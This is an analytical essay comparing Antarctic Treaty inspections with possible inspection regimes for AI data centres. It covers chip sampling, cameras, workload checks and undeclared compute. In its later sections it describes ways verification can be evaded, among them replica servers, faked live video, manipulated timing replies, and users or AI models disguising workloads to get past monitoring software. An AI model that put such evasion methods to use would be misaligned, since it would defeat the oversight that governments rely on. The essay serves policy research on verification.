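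Mayer points to another possible military gain, since the waters around Antarctica include the Drake Passage, a main route between the Atlantic and the Pacific. But the inspection system largely excludes ships on the high seas, and an antenna may be lawful. The limited military gain therefore explains why there are no fortresses better than it explains why there have been no findings about electronics.

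Another explanation is that inspections deter violations. Muntean argued in January 2026 that the latest American visit demonstrated the "significant oversight and deterrence benefits" of the system. Governments do use their right to inspect, but the number of inspections cannot show that they led any government to give up a military plan.

How often inspectors visit suggests which plans inspection could deter. If visits came at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one visit in t years would be 1 − e^(−t/T). Over the long run, a station receives an average of one visit every 10 to 17 years, and CSIS gives 25 years as a station's normal design life.

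| Illegal activity | At the long-run rate of visits | At the rate since 2020 (one in 76 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation that stays for 25 years | 77 to 92% | 28% |
| Activity that lasts one year | 6 to 10% | 1% |

A government could reasonably have risked a short exercise, but it would have had to expect foreign observers to visit a permanent missile site eventually. The figures are only the chances of a visit, and observers would still have had to recognise what they saw.

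Molodezhnaya is a small test of whether fear of inspection is the main thing that prevents violations. Nobody inspected the station on the ground for 37 years, which would have made it a good place to break the rules, but the Australian inspectors found mostly ruins. This is weak evidence, because the station was largely abandoned and had locked rooms, but it fits the view that there was little to gain from a violation. Progress station would be a better test, because people live there all year and it had gone just as long without a known inspection until January 2026. The American report on that visit therefore deserves close reading.

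Deterrence also depends on whether rival states can reach the stations they want to inspect. Mayer notes that the United States announced in December that it would give up its last dedicated Antarctic research ship, and that Australia and New Zealand provided logistics for the January inspection. Two of the five stations on that trip were Australian, so the Australian government almost certainly knew about the visit in advance.

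### What Article I lets armed forces do

Armed forces work openly in Antarctica without breaching the treaty. DVIDS's *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* describes the American military's annual supply operation, in which the Air Force, Navy, Army and Coast Guard support the civilian National Science Foundation. One of the cargo ships carried ice cores home for scientific study.

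In February 2026 Admiral Steve Koehler, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, toured McMurdo station. *READOUT* (Boan, 2026), a Navy news release, describes the service members Koehler met as working "to safeguard national security interests" by keeping the continent peaceful. Mayer reports that Argentina landed a military Saab 340 transport plane on the new airstrip at its Petrel base in the 2024–25 season.

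If a Chinese fleet commander toured Zhongshan and the Chinese navy described the visit in the same words, many people in Washington would probably take it as proof of militarisation. The American Foreign Policy Council's list of worrying signs includes an airfield, icebreakers and soldiers at research stations, all of which the United States also has in Antarctica. Whether they breach Article I depends on their purpose, which the list does not establish.

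The treaty's exception for military personnel is broad, so observers who meet soldiers do not report a violation. But Article I bans weapons tests and fortifications by name, and the most likely reason no observer has reported one is still that states have complied.

Some concerns would remain even if every state complied with the treaty. CSIS accepts that China and Russia are doing nothing illegal by cooperating in Antarctica, but argues that legal activities could still challenge American interests. Inspection reports cannot resolve such concerns because observers check only whether states follow the treaty's rules.

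### Courtesy and the missing court

Observers may also withhold criticism to protect good relations. Rusk told the first American team to keep such relations in mind, and observers still depend on their hosts for tours, answers and sometimes a place to sleep. In 2020, station staff welcomed the American team warmly at every site, and the team described each station in its report as "well-managed and impressive".

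Courtesy probably affects the tone of a report more than its facts, as the harsh Australian assessment of Molodezhnaya suggests. The Pentagon published its suspicions about Chinese facilities two years after the American inspection of 2020, and a government willing to do so would be unlikely to leave the discovery of a weapons store unreported out of politeness. Courtesy may have more influence between allies, who have carried out many of the inspections, or where the evidence is ambiguous.

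The consensus rule may also discourage governments from publicly accusing one another of violations. A government with ambiguous evidence that an antenna has a military use can expect the other government to deny the charge and no ruling to follow, and publishing the evidence might reveal how it was obtained. If such governments stay silent, published reports omit mainly the doubtful cases, which most concern critics today.

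### What a visitor could learn at Troll

Dual-use equipment creates a different problem, because observers can inspect it thoroughly and still not know what it is for. The satellite ground station at Norway's Troll research station, in Dronning Maud Land, is a good example because much of its history is public.

Kongsberg's *Establishing satellite station in the Antarctic* announced the project, called TrollSat. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), owned equally by a defence company and the Norwegian Space Centre, decided to build TrollSat because it had signed a contract with Orbimage, a company in Virginia, to control its OrbView-5 satellite and download the data. The contract was worth 43 million kroner at first and potentially 199 million over ten years. With stations near both poles, KSAT could deliver satellite images to its customers much sooner.

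Fast delivery is useful to both weather services and armies. The announcement names Orbimage as the customer but not the people who would use its pictures. According to the volunteer-written National Aeronautics and Space Administration Wiki, Norway's foreign ministry rejected a concern that downloading satellite data at Troll might violate the treaty. The wiki also says the Norwegian Polar Institute agreed to supply power and maintenance in return for free use of the station for its own transmissions. So the institute's staff at Troll could answer every question honestly without knowing what KSAT's customers did with their data.

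KSAT presents Troll station as a civilian facility. KSAT's *Troll in Antarctica* describes a focus on weather and climate data and forecasts a total of 23 antennas, including ten new ones built in two seasons. KSAT's *Celebrating 15 years at Troll Station* calls it the only commercial ground station in Antarctica. German and South African observers visited Troll in January 2013, according to the catalogue entry for the German Federal Foreign Office (2013) report. But even a simple count of antennas soon goes out of date at a site that can add ten in two seasons.

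An observer at Troll today could answer some questions by looking, but others would require records or intelligence:

| Question | What a visit could show | What else an observer would need |
|---|---|---|
| How many antennas are there, and how big are they? | A full count, to compare with KSAT's figure | Nothing |
| Can the station send commands to satellites? | Transmitters and control equipment | Perhaps a technical expert |
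| Which satellites does it serve? | A schedule, if staff agree to show it | Licences, contact logs or radio recordings over several weeks |
| What do the data contain? | Very little if the operator encrypts them | Decryption keys or the customer's cooperation |
| Who uses the data, and for what? | Only what staff say | Customer contracts, or intelligence about the user |

Because the right of access does not clearly cover documents or computer files, KSAT could show observers every dish and rack of electronics while keeping its contracts and logs private. Domes cover many satellite antennas, so observers outside may not even be able to see which way a dish points.

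Timing makes the task harder. Suppose a station downloads military images once a day, in a ten-minute contact. Observers who arrive at a random time and stay for four hours have about a 17 per cent chance of being there during some part of it. They would also have to distinguish that contact from the civilian ones, and a station with 36 hours' warning could skip it.

Radio recordings would help more than a longer tour. A receiver left near the station for several weeks could record which satellites transmitted as they passed and at what frequencies. It would not show who later used the data. The host might also refuse it, because the treaty does not mention monitoring equipment.

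Norwegian licensing decisions suggest that detecting military use depends heavily on paperwork. Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station’s military use* reports that Norway's communications regulator refused an American application to use the Svalbard station, the Arctic sister of TrollSat in Antarctica. The application concerned a satellite that was designed to photograph clouds and paid for by the US Air Force. An observer watching an antenna follow that satellite would have seen an ordinary weather download, because only the funding showed a military connection. The article adds that an American company had earlier failed to get permission to use TrollSat, which is restricted to peaceful purposes. Frontier India is a minor outlet and gives no details of the Antarctic case, but if the report is accurate, the regulator's files contain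 evidence about the use of Troll that inspectors could not get by touring the station.

### Disputed equipment at Chinese stations

The same limits apply to Qinling, China's newest station, where the political suspicion is much greater. Hart, an analyst, told VOA that the main potential for dual use lay in antennas and other electronics that can communicate with Chinese satellites. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research organisation, cites a 2023 report in which CSIS thought the station's position might allow it to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, as well as data transmitted by rockets launched there.

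These claims concern what the equipment could do from that position. A visitor could partly test them by checking which frequencies the receivers cover and whether an antenna can turn towards a passing rocket. But the same antenna could receive scientific data and a rocket's signals at different times, so these checks would not show how it is used.

Australian and American observers reported no violations at the site of China's Qinling station in 2020, when it had only a temporary facility. Qinling opened in February 2024, and neither the Australian inspection of 2023 nor the American one of 2026 included it. The 2020 reports are therefore not evidence about the station's present antennas.

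American observers visited Zhongshan in January 2026. Yi and Gu's *Beneath polar sky, China's Antarctic telescopes unlock cosmic secrets* describes an array of optical telescopes there and a radio telescope with a 3.2-metre aperture. Astronomers have good reason to use such instruments in Antarctica. An observer could still ask how fast an optical telescope can turn, because tracking low satellites, which cross the sky in minutes, requires much faster movement than following stars. But a fast mount would not prove a military purpose, since tracking space debris requires the same speed.

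Optical telescopes need darkness, and the sun does not set at Zhongshan in mid-January, so the American team could hardly have seen them in use. The telescopes' logs and stored images from the previous winter would be far better evidence, if China were willing to share them.

### How much the clean record proves

A calculation shows how much the record proves under ideal conditions, where inspectors choose sites at random and visits are independent. If a fraction p of sites is in violation at any time, and a visit to such a site has a chance d of detecting the violation, then each visit finds a violation with probability pd. The chance that n visits all find nothing is (1 − pd)^n.

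Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest plausible violation rate, called the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a record with no detected violations would occur less than one time in 20. The bound is roughly 3/(n × d), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Two values of n are available: the 386 site visits up to 2015 and the 60 inspections up to February 2020. On the assumption that none of them detected a military violation, the bounds are:

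| Sample | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 site visits | 0.8% | 8% | 78% |
| 60 inspections | 5% | 50% | no useful bound |

With 76 stations, a rate of 0.8 per cent is less than one station, 8 per cent is about six and 50 per cent is 38. The chance of detection therefore matters more than the choice between the two samples. It should be close to 1 for an airfield defended by missile launchers and perhaps 0.1 for a few crates of weapons in a crowded warehouse. For the military use of data from an ordinary-looking antenna, it may well be below 0.01. If the chance of detection is below about 0.008, even 386 visits that found no violation set no limit on the rate, because the bound exceeds 100 per cent.

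The figure of 386 also overstates the number of station visits, since it includes ships, huts and historic sites. If only 62 per cent of the visits were to stations, as in one ten-year sample, n falls to about 239 and the first two bounds rise to 1.3 and 13 per cent.

Real visits are not independent. The same team usually inspects several sites on one trip, so an observer who cannot recognise a military receiver will miss one at every stop. Staff at the first station can also warn the others. Repeated visits to the same station add less information than visits to new ones, because a station that was clean last year is probably clean this year. If all the visits on each trip were completely dependent, the right sample size would be the 60 inspections rather than the 386 visits. The effective sample size is somewhere between the two, though it could be below 60 if blind spots are shared and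 persist from trip to trip.

Observers favour sites that are easy to reach rather than choosing at random. They mostly come in summer with some warning, which would give a cheating state time to hide something and rarely inspected places to hide it. Even governments that are active in inspections take long breaks between them. *Inspections in the Antarctic*, published by the German environment agency (UBA), notes that Germany's 2013 inspection was its first in 14 years.

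The choice of sites can also make the record more reassuring. If observers concentrate on the most suspicious sites and still find nothing, the violation rate elsewhere may well be lower than the formula implies. The United States apparently chose the Larsemann Hills partly out of suspicion. Across all inspections, though, convenience seems to have influenced the choice of sites more than suspicion has.

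Finally, the calculation treats a visit in 1975 as evidence about today. The known inspections from January 2020 to January 2026 covered only 19 sites. Even if detection was perfect and every visit found nothing, the formula would give a bound of about 16 per cent. With a detection chance of one in ten, it would give no bound. The average also covers all countries. If only one government were tempted to cheat, visits to its stations would be far more informative than visits to others.

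### Critics and defenders

Critics and defenders of the system often judge it by different standards. Press and McGee acknowledge that some academics and think tanks consider inspections unable to detect dual-use technology or "covert militarisation". They choose not to debate this claim, arguing instead that reporting and inspections can give the parties "mutual assurance" that others obey the main rules. The article published by the Lowy Institute makes a similarly limited defence, that inspections assure states of "reasonable compliance" by the others. It also notes that analysts disagree about whether Qinling increases the security risk to Australia.

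That defence is sound for bases, fortifications and large weapons. These are hard to hide and must arrive by ship, and over several decades an observer would probably have come across a permanent installation. The defence is much weaker for electronics. Mayer, one of the more worried writers, sees the danger in dual-use infrastructure and in the United States' shrinking ability to observe it independently. She does not expect militarisation in the traditional sense either.

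The critics have shown that equipment could serve military purposes and that observers might not be able to tell whether it does, but they have not proved a violation. Gray's allegation would add something new if he or the administration named a station, a unit or a piece of equipment, because other governments could then send observers to check.

CSIS recommends that governments first compile an inventory of telescopes, communications equipment and satellite infrastructure from the findings of past inspections. If necessary, they would add new fields to the information that states must file. Observers could then check the entries on site. This would improve knowledge of what equipment exists, but not of how its owners use it.

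Even with better information, governments could agree on every fact about an antenna and still disagree about whether receiving pictures for an army breaches the treaty, because the treaty does not define military measures. The CSIS list of equipment to study includes infrastructure for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and for the American GPS. Civilians and armed forces use both systems. A definition strict enough to prohibit a BeiDou station could also prohibit its American equivalent, so both Washington and Beijing have a reason to leave the term undefined.

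## What a visit to an AI facility could verify

An observer at Troll can count the antennas without learning who uses their data, and a visitor to an AI facility would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. An AI facility is a data centre where companies or governments train and run AI models, or a laboratory that develops them. If two rival states promised to use their facilities only for peaceful purposes and gave each other the Antarctic Treaty's inspection rights, an observer could enter every room at any time but would have no clear right to read files or attach instruments.

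No states have agreed to inspections like these for AI facilities. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check limits on AI, but most of their methods need more rights than the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors.

### What an observer could see

A large data centre consists mainly of halls filled with racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers. A server built for AI often contains eight specialised chips. An observer could confirm the site's location, pace out the halls, and read the ratings on the transformers, backup generators and cooling plant. Power and cooling limit how many chips a site can run, and a substation is hard to hide. By opening racks, the observer could also see what type of chip they hold and estimate how many there are.

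An observer could also see guards and some of the tenants. Many data centres rent space to several customers, and an army that rented some might keep its servers in a locked cage with its own staff. A right to enter every room would cover the cage. But if a contractor had signed the lease, the labels on the servers might carry only the contractor's name, and the observer would need to see the contract to find out who the contractor was working for.

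An observer cannot see the workload, meaning the computation that the chips are carrying out. Racks that train a weather model look much like racks that train a model to pick targets. Most customers connect from elsewhere and appear on site only as entries in account records. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored as a computer file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards, so someone could carry a model out of the building in a pocket during the visit.

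### The capacity of a 100-megawatt site

Power supply and chip type together give a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats 10 megawatts as enough for about 10,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a standard unit. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could run 100,000 H100s. This estimate is generous, because NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which would allow only about 80,000 chips even before accounting for cooling.

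The largest training run that the site could complete in 90 days depends on three more numbers:

- An H100 has a nominal speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training.
- Training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the nominal speed, because chips spend time waiting for data.
- Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations, so the site could complete a training run about 30 times as large.

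The estimate could easily be too low. Chips newer than the H100, which dates from 2022, do more work per watt, and an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision. If newer chips and 8-bit precision each doubled the total, it would reach 1.2 × 10^27. An observer can read the chip type off a label but cannot see which precision the operator uses.

Several proposed agreements would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, and Koopmanschap and Barten list their limits. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, the 100,000 H100s would reach them in these times:

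| Proposed limit (operations) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 289 days |

An annual visit would therefore be almost useless for enforcing the two lower limits. The observer could see that the site was able to break them, which was already clear from the power supply, but not whether it had done so on any of the other 364 days. Visits would work much better for enforcing a limit on the number of chips, because 100,000 chips are hard to move in and out between inspections.

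### Counting chips by sample

An observer who can't examine all 100,000 chips at a site can still check the declared inventory with a random sample. Suppose the operator provides a list of serial numbers and 1 per cent of the entries are false, because the chip is missing or of another type. By the same formula as for the Antarctic visits, a random sample of 299 entries has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry, since the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. The required sample would be nearly the same size for a site ten times as large. At two minutes per chip, the check takes about ten hours of work, or an afternoon for a team of three.

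Whether it is enough to detect a 1 per cent share depends on the rule. One per cent of the chips at this site is 1,000 chips, which could perform 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, three times the lowest limit in the table. Detecting a 0.1 per cent share with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks.

The observer must also choose the chips individually. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would be quicker and would cover about 300 chips, but if the false entries filled whole servers, as they probably would, the chance of catching one would be only 32 per cent. A sample drawn from the operator's list also can't reveal unlisted chips. To find those, the observer would have to choose rack positions at random and check that each chip there is on the list.

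A mismatch may come from routine replacement rather than cheating. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, our imaginary site would replace 450 chips a year. If the list were a year out of date, a sample of 300 chips would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one innocent mismatch.

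Serial numbers can also make missing equipment appear to be present. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

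Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should obtain the names of the operator's representatives beforehand and check their credentials on arrival, check stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. A stronger but slower check is to have a running chip identify itself with the secret cryptographic key that its maker built in. If inspectors taking a quick look recognized only half of the false chips they examined, they would have to double the sample to about 600.

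### Hidden rooms and the time between visits

An operator could hide undeclared chips behind a wall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs. IAEA inspectors also visit during construction, when a concealed room or pipe is easier to spot. Inspectors at a data centre could also compare the electrical equipment with the declared chips. If the transformers could supply 100 megawatts and the declared chips needed only 60, the operator would have to explain the difference.

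Cameras could monitor the halls after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The IAEA already uses cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who covers one appears on the other's recording. They also warn that AI can now generate fake live video of a compliant facility, so inspectors should control the video link and ask staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code.

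Two further methods check where chips are without a visit. An inspecting government could pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to the government's embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to fetch them from another continent unnoticed. It could also send a chip a signal from a server whose location is known and measure how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own. An owner could delay replies to make a chip's position less certain, or use unusually fast connections to make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

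Avellar and Grunewald wrote about American export controls, under which one government sets the conditions of a sale. Two equal rivals would have to agree on each of these measures, and a state that makes its own chips could not be expected to hand them in at a foreign embassy.

### Confirming the workload

To learn what the chips were used for, inspectors would have to start from the operator's account. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare which large computations they have run, with technical measures to protect their secrets. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work took place as described and that it accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

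Inspectors can test the description by repeating part of the training. An operator normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors randomly pick a stretch between two copies, run it again on chips that both sides trust, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. The inspecting state would supply and guard these chips, while the host would control what information left the room. However, a skilled cheat may be able to fabricate copies that pass, and tests to expose such forgeries need more research.

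Inspectors can test whether a site has declared all its work by comparing the declared jobs with the site's total capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Sensors that measure the chips' power draw would show how heavily they had been used, and any large difference between that use and the declared jobs would need explaining.

Even a 5 per cent margin of error, which would be respectable for an indirect measurement, leaves about 11 million chip-hours unexplained. That is enough for 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the largest training runs of 2024 used. Baker and colleagues therefore see such sensors as useful mainly where a fairly small undeclared share of computation does not matter. They expect that share to become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with less computation.

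Network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, could show whether the traffic fits the declared jobs. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes fingerprinting data at the link between the whole cluster and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors can later use it to check that the records an operator shows them match what passed through the link. One link is much easier to guard than thousands of servers, but this method would miss traffic that stays inside the building.

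Some methods would restrict the chips instead of watching them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. This would be a promising way to enforce a ban on large training runs, but it would not prevent military use, because an army that already has a model only needs to run it.

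The chips' security features could in principle sign a record of every program the chips run, which would be far more exact than any outside measurement. Wasil and colleagues think site inspections probably won't be able to detect forbidden training runs until chips keep some kind of activity log. But the inspecting state would have to trust hardware that its rival owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough, and note that Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024.

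Staff are a simpler source of information. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Inspectors could interview employees or give them a protected way to report violations. These methods would work less well against a small, carefully chosen team, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may need to know about a secret project.

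The methods differ greatly in how soon inspectors could use them, according to Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Avellar and Grunewald:

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit with a sample of serial numbers | Number, type and location of chips | Ready |
| Comparison of the building with its plans | No hidden halls | Established at nuclear sites |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Chips stay where they are | Established at nuclear sites |
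| Staff interviews and protected reporting | Any violation that staff know about | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Timed signals | Approximate location of running chips | Prototype exists; perhaps a year |
| Power sensors on chips | Total amount of work | Needs development |
| Network taps | Traffic fits the declared jobs | Needs development, in part new hardware |
| Re-running samples of work | Declared jobs are genuine | Needs trusted chips and better tests against forgery |
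| Signed records from the chips | Exact programs and data | Needs much more secure chips |

The verification methods that are ready all concern buildings, hardware or people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. It cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Governments that wanted to check workloads would first have to pay for several years of development.

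### Sites that nobody has declared

All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where to go. In Antarctica they usually do, because there are only 76 stations and almost nothing else for hundreds of kilometres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most of these may have nothing to do with AI. At the Antarctic rate of about seven site visits a year, inspectors would need between 46 and 182 years to visit each of them once.

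Satellites could narrow the search. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. One computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could hide a larger site by putting it underground or next to a power station, or by pumping its heat into a lake.

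Sales records allow another estimate. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were comparable to H100s, they would fill ten sites of 100 megawatts. They are very unlikely to all be in one secret place, but a rival government could not rule out a sizeable hidden cluster.

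A right of access to "any or all areas" would still be valuable, because observers could go to a suspicious building and see within an hour whether it contained AI chips. Monitoring equipment at declared sites can't do this, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because so few companies make them.

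### One model, many users

Even if inspectors found every site, counted the chips and confirmed each declared job, they could not tell whether a state was using its models peacefully. They could put an upper limit on how much computing the state was doing, and perhaps say which models it had trained.

Military activity in Antarctica usually needs something on site, such as soldiers, a weapon or at least an antenna. An AI model can serve an army from a data centre on another continent, using only equipment that a civilian customer would also need. The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, an American military platform that runs on Palantir software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The platform runs Claude,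 according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). Claude is a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, which also sells it for programming and office work.

One missile that day hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said this kind of use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

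Amodei's answer suggests that even full access to a developer's offices and data centres might not reveal how a military customer used its model in a particular operation. An observer in the data centres where Claude was running on 28 February would have seen chips at work, but not whether they were processing intelligence reports or spreadsheets. Any evidence would be with the customer, and the Pentagon or Palantir may well have logs that Anthropic has not seen.

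A developer's records can sometimes reveal a military purpose. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* described Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Anthropic presumably noticed this from the user's account or requests, which a visitor to a data centre would not see.

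Even complete records of requests would not always show whether a use was military. Planning routes for a hundred lorries is the same task for an army as for a relief agency, and a careful user can break a military problem into questions that look harmless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a related problem with software that sorts permitted from forbidden workloads, since users or AI models may disguise their work to get past it.

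A narrower rule might be easier to check. Baker and colleagues mention a possible limit on advanced models that developers specialise for military purposes. Inspectors might enforce it by examining the training data for material such as weapons data. Baker and colleagues add that small models often suffice for narrow military tasks and need too little computing for the proposed methods to detect reliably. The rule would also not cover the Maven case if the military was using an ordinary commercial model.

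Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of their ten methods fit this pattern. They consider on-site inspection highly effective for establishing where chips are, but they offer only two methods for establishing what customers use the chips for. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer. Neither method covers what the customer does with the results.

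### Promises that a visit could check

How useful the visits are would thus depend largely on what the two states had promised each other. With Antarctic rights, plus permission to read serial numbers and test whether chips work, observers could check some clauses fairly well:

| Clause | Could a visit check it? |
|---|---|
| No undeclared AI facility | Yes at a place that someone already suspects, but not across a whole country |
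| No more than a fixed number of chips at a site | Yes, by random sample |
| No military tenant | Largely, if the clause covers servers and staff on site; a tenant behind a contractor needs records |
| No training run above a fixed size | Only if the site is too small for one; otherwise this needs records and instruments |
| No model specialised for military purposes | No, this needs tests of the model and its training data |
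| No military use of a model's outputs | No, and even the developer's records may not be enough |

If the clause on tenants copied the Antarctic exception for soldiers doing peaceful work, observers who found an army's servers would again have to argue about what the servers were for. A flat ban on military servers and staff at declared sites would avoid that argument, but the armed forces could still connect from outside as ordinary customers, or use their own data centre if the agreement allowed one.

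A limit on chips, like the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions, concerns physical facts that an inspector can confirm. States could also make a general promise of peaceful use, but they would have to rely on intelligence or each other's word to know whether anyone was keeping that promise.

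## Whether states would open AI facilities to each other

Even counting chips requires the host government to let foreign inspectors into the building. The Antarctic Treaty parties have admitted foreign inspectors to their stations for more than sixty years, but under unusually easy conditions. The stations had little military value, held few secrets, and were in known locations. The treaty had also frozen the territorial claims, and every inspecting state ran stations that others could inspect.

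### The Antarctic conditions applied to AI

AI's military value is the hardest difference to remove. The Soviet Union opened a handful of research stations to inspectors, while an AI data centre can help an army choose targets, as the Maven system did in Iran. Governments also want to stay ahead of their rivals in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Even they list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks and accept that governments do not yet want the treaty.

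Antarctic stations held so few secrets that American officials could plan to protect their classified papers without closing any rooms. At an AI facility, the most valuable things on site are secrets, such as the weights of unreleased models, the training data and the code. An inspector who managed to copy a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas an inspector who counts missiles learns only how many there are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that no AI company had then reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Inspectors would add another risk at facilities that were already poorly defended, though a rival's spies may already have some of what an inspector could steal.

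Sovereignty is simpler in one respect, because nobody disputes which country has jurisdiction over a data centre in Virginia. But the host's laws govern entry, and many sites are private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with inspection rules that allow for this. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to grant the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. An AI agreement would probably need a similar clause, and companies could use it to delay a visit in court.

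A treaty could do more about the number of sites. Belfield argues that the most advanced AI depends on such large and visible buildings that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared sites, or "dark compute", a critical challenge. Scher and colleagues would create the Antarctic condition by law, requiring each state to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities within 120 days. The treaty might also require that inspectors be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport.

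An AI agreement could easily give states the same inspection rights, but some would risk more than others. The country with the better models would risk more from each visit, and a state with no large AI facilities could inspect everyone else and risk nothing. The Antarctic Treaty limits this problem by largely reserving inspection for states that do research on the continent. An AI agreement could likewise reserve inspection for states that host large AI facilities, but other states would then have to rely on those states' reports.

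### What other treaties traded for access

Some treaties have opened far more sensitive places than research stations to inspection, usually by restricting what inspectors may do there. The Outer Space Treaty followed the Antarctic approach more closely, but only for places where nobody had built anything.

| Agreement | Terms of access | What the terms protect | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
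| New START (United States and Russia, 2011 to 2026) | 18 short-notice visits a year to declared nuclear sites, to check specific items | Everything at a base that the treaty does not limit | Visits to undeclared sites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Any site, on at least 12 hours' notice, under managed access | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Speed, since the host may have days to prepare |
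| Nuclear safeguards | Regular visits by international inspectors, with cameras and seals in between | Commercial secrets, and the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers | Equal treatment of states |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Reciprocal visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with reasonable notice | Satellites and launch sites | Any check on most military activity in space |

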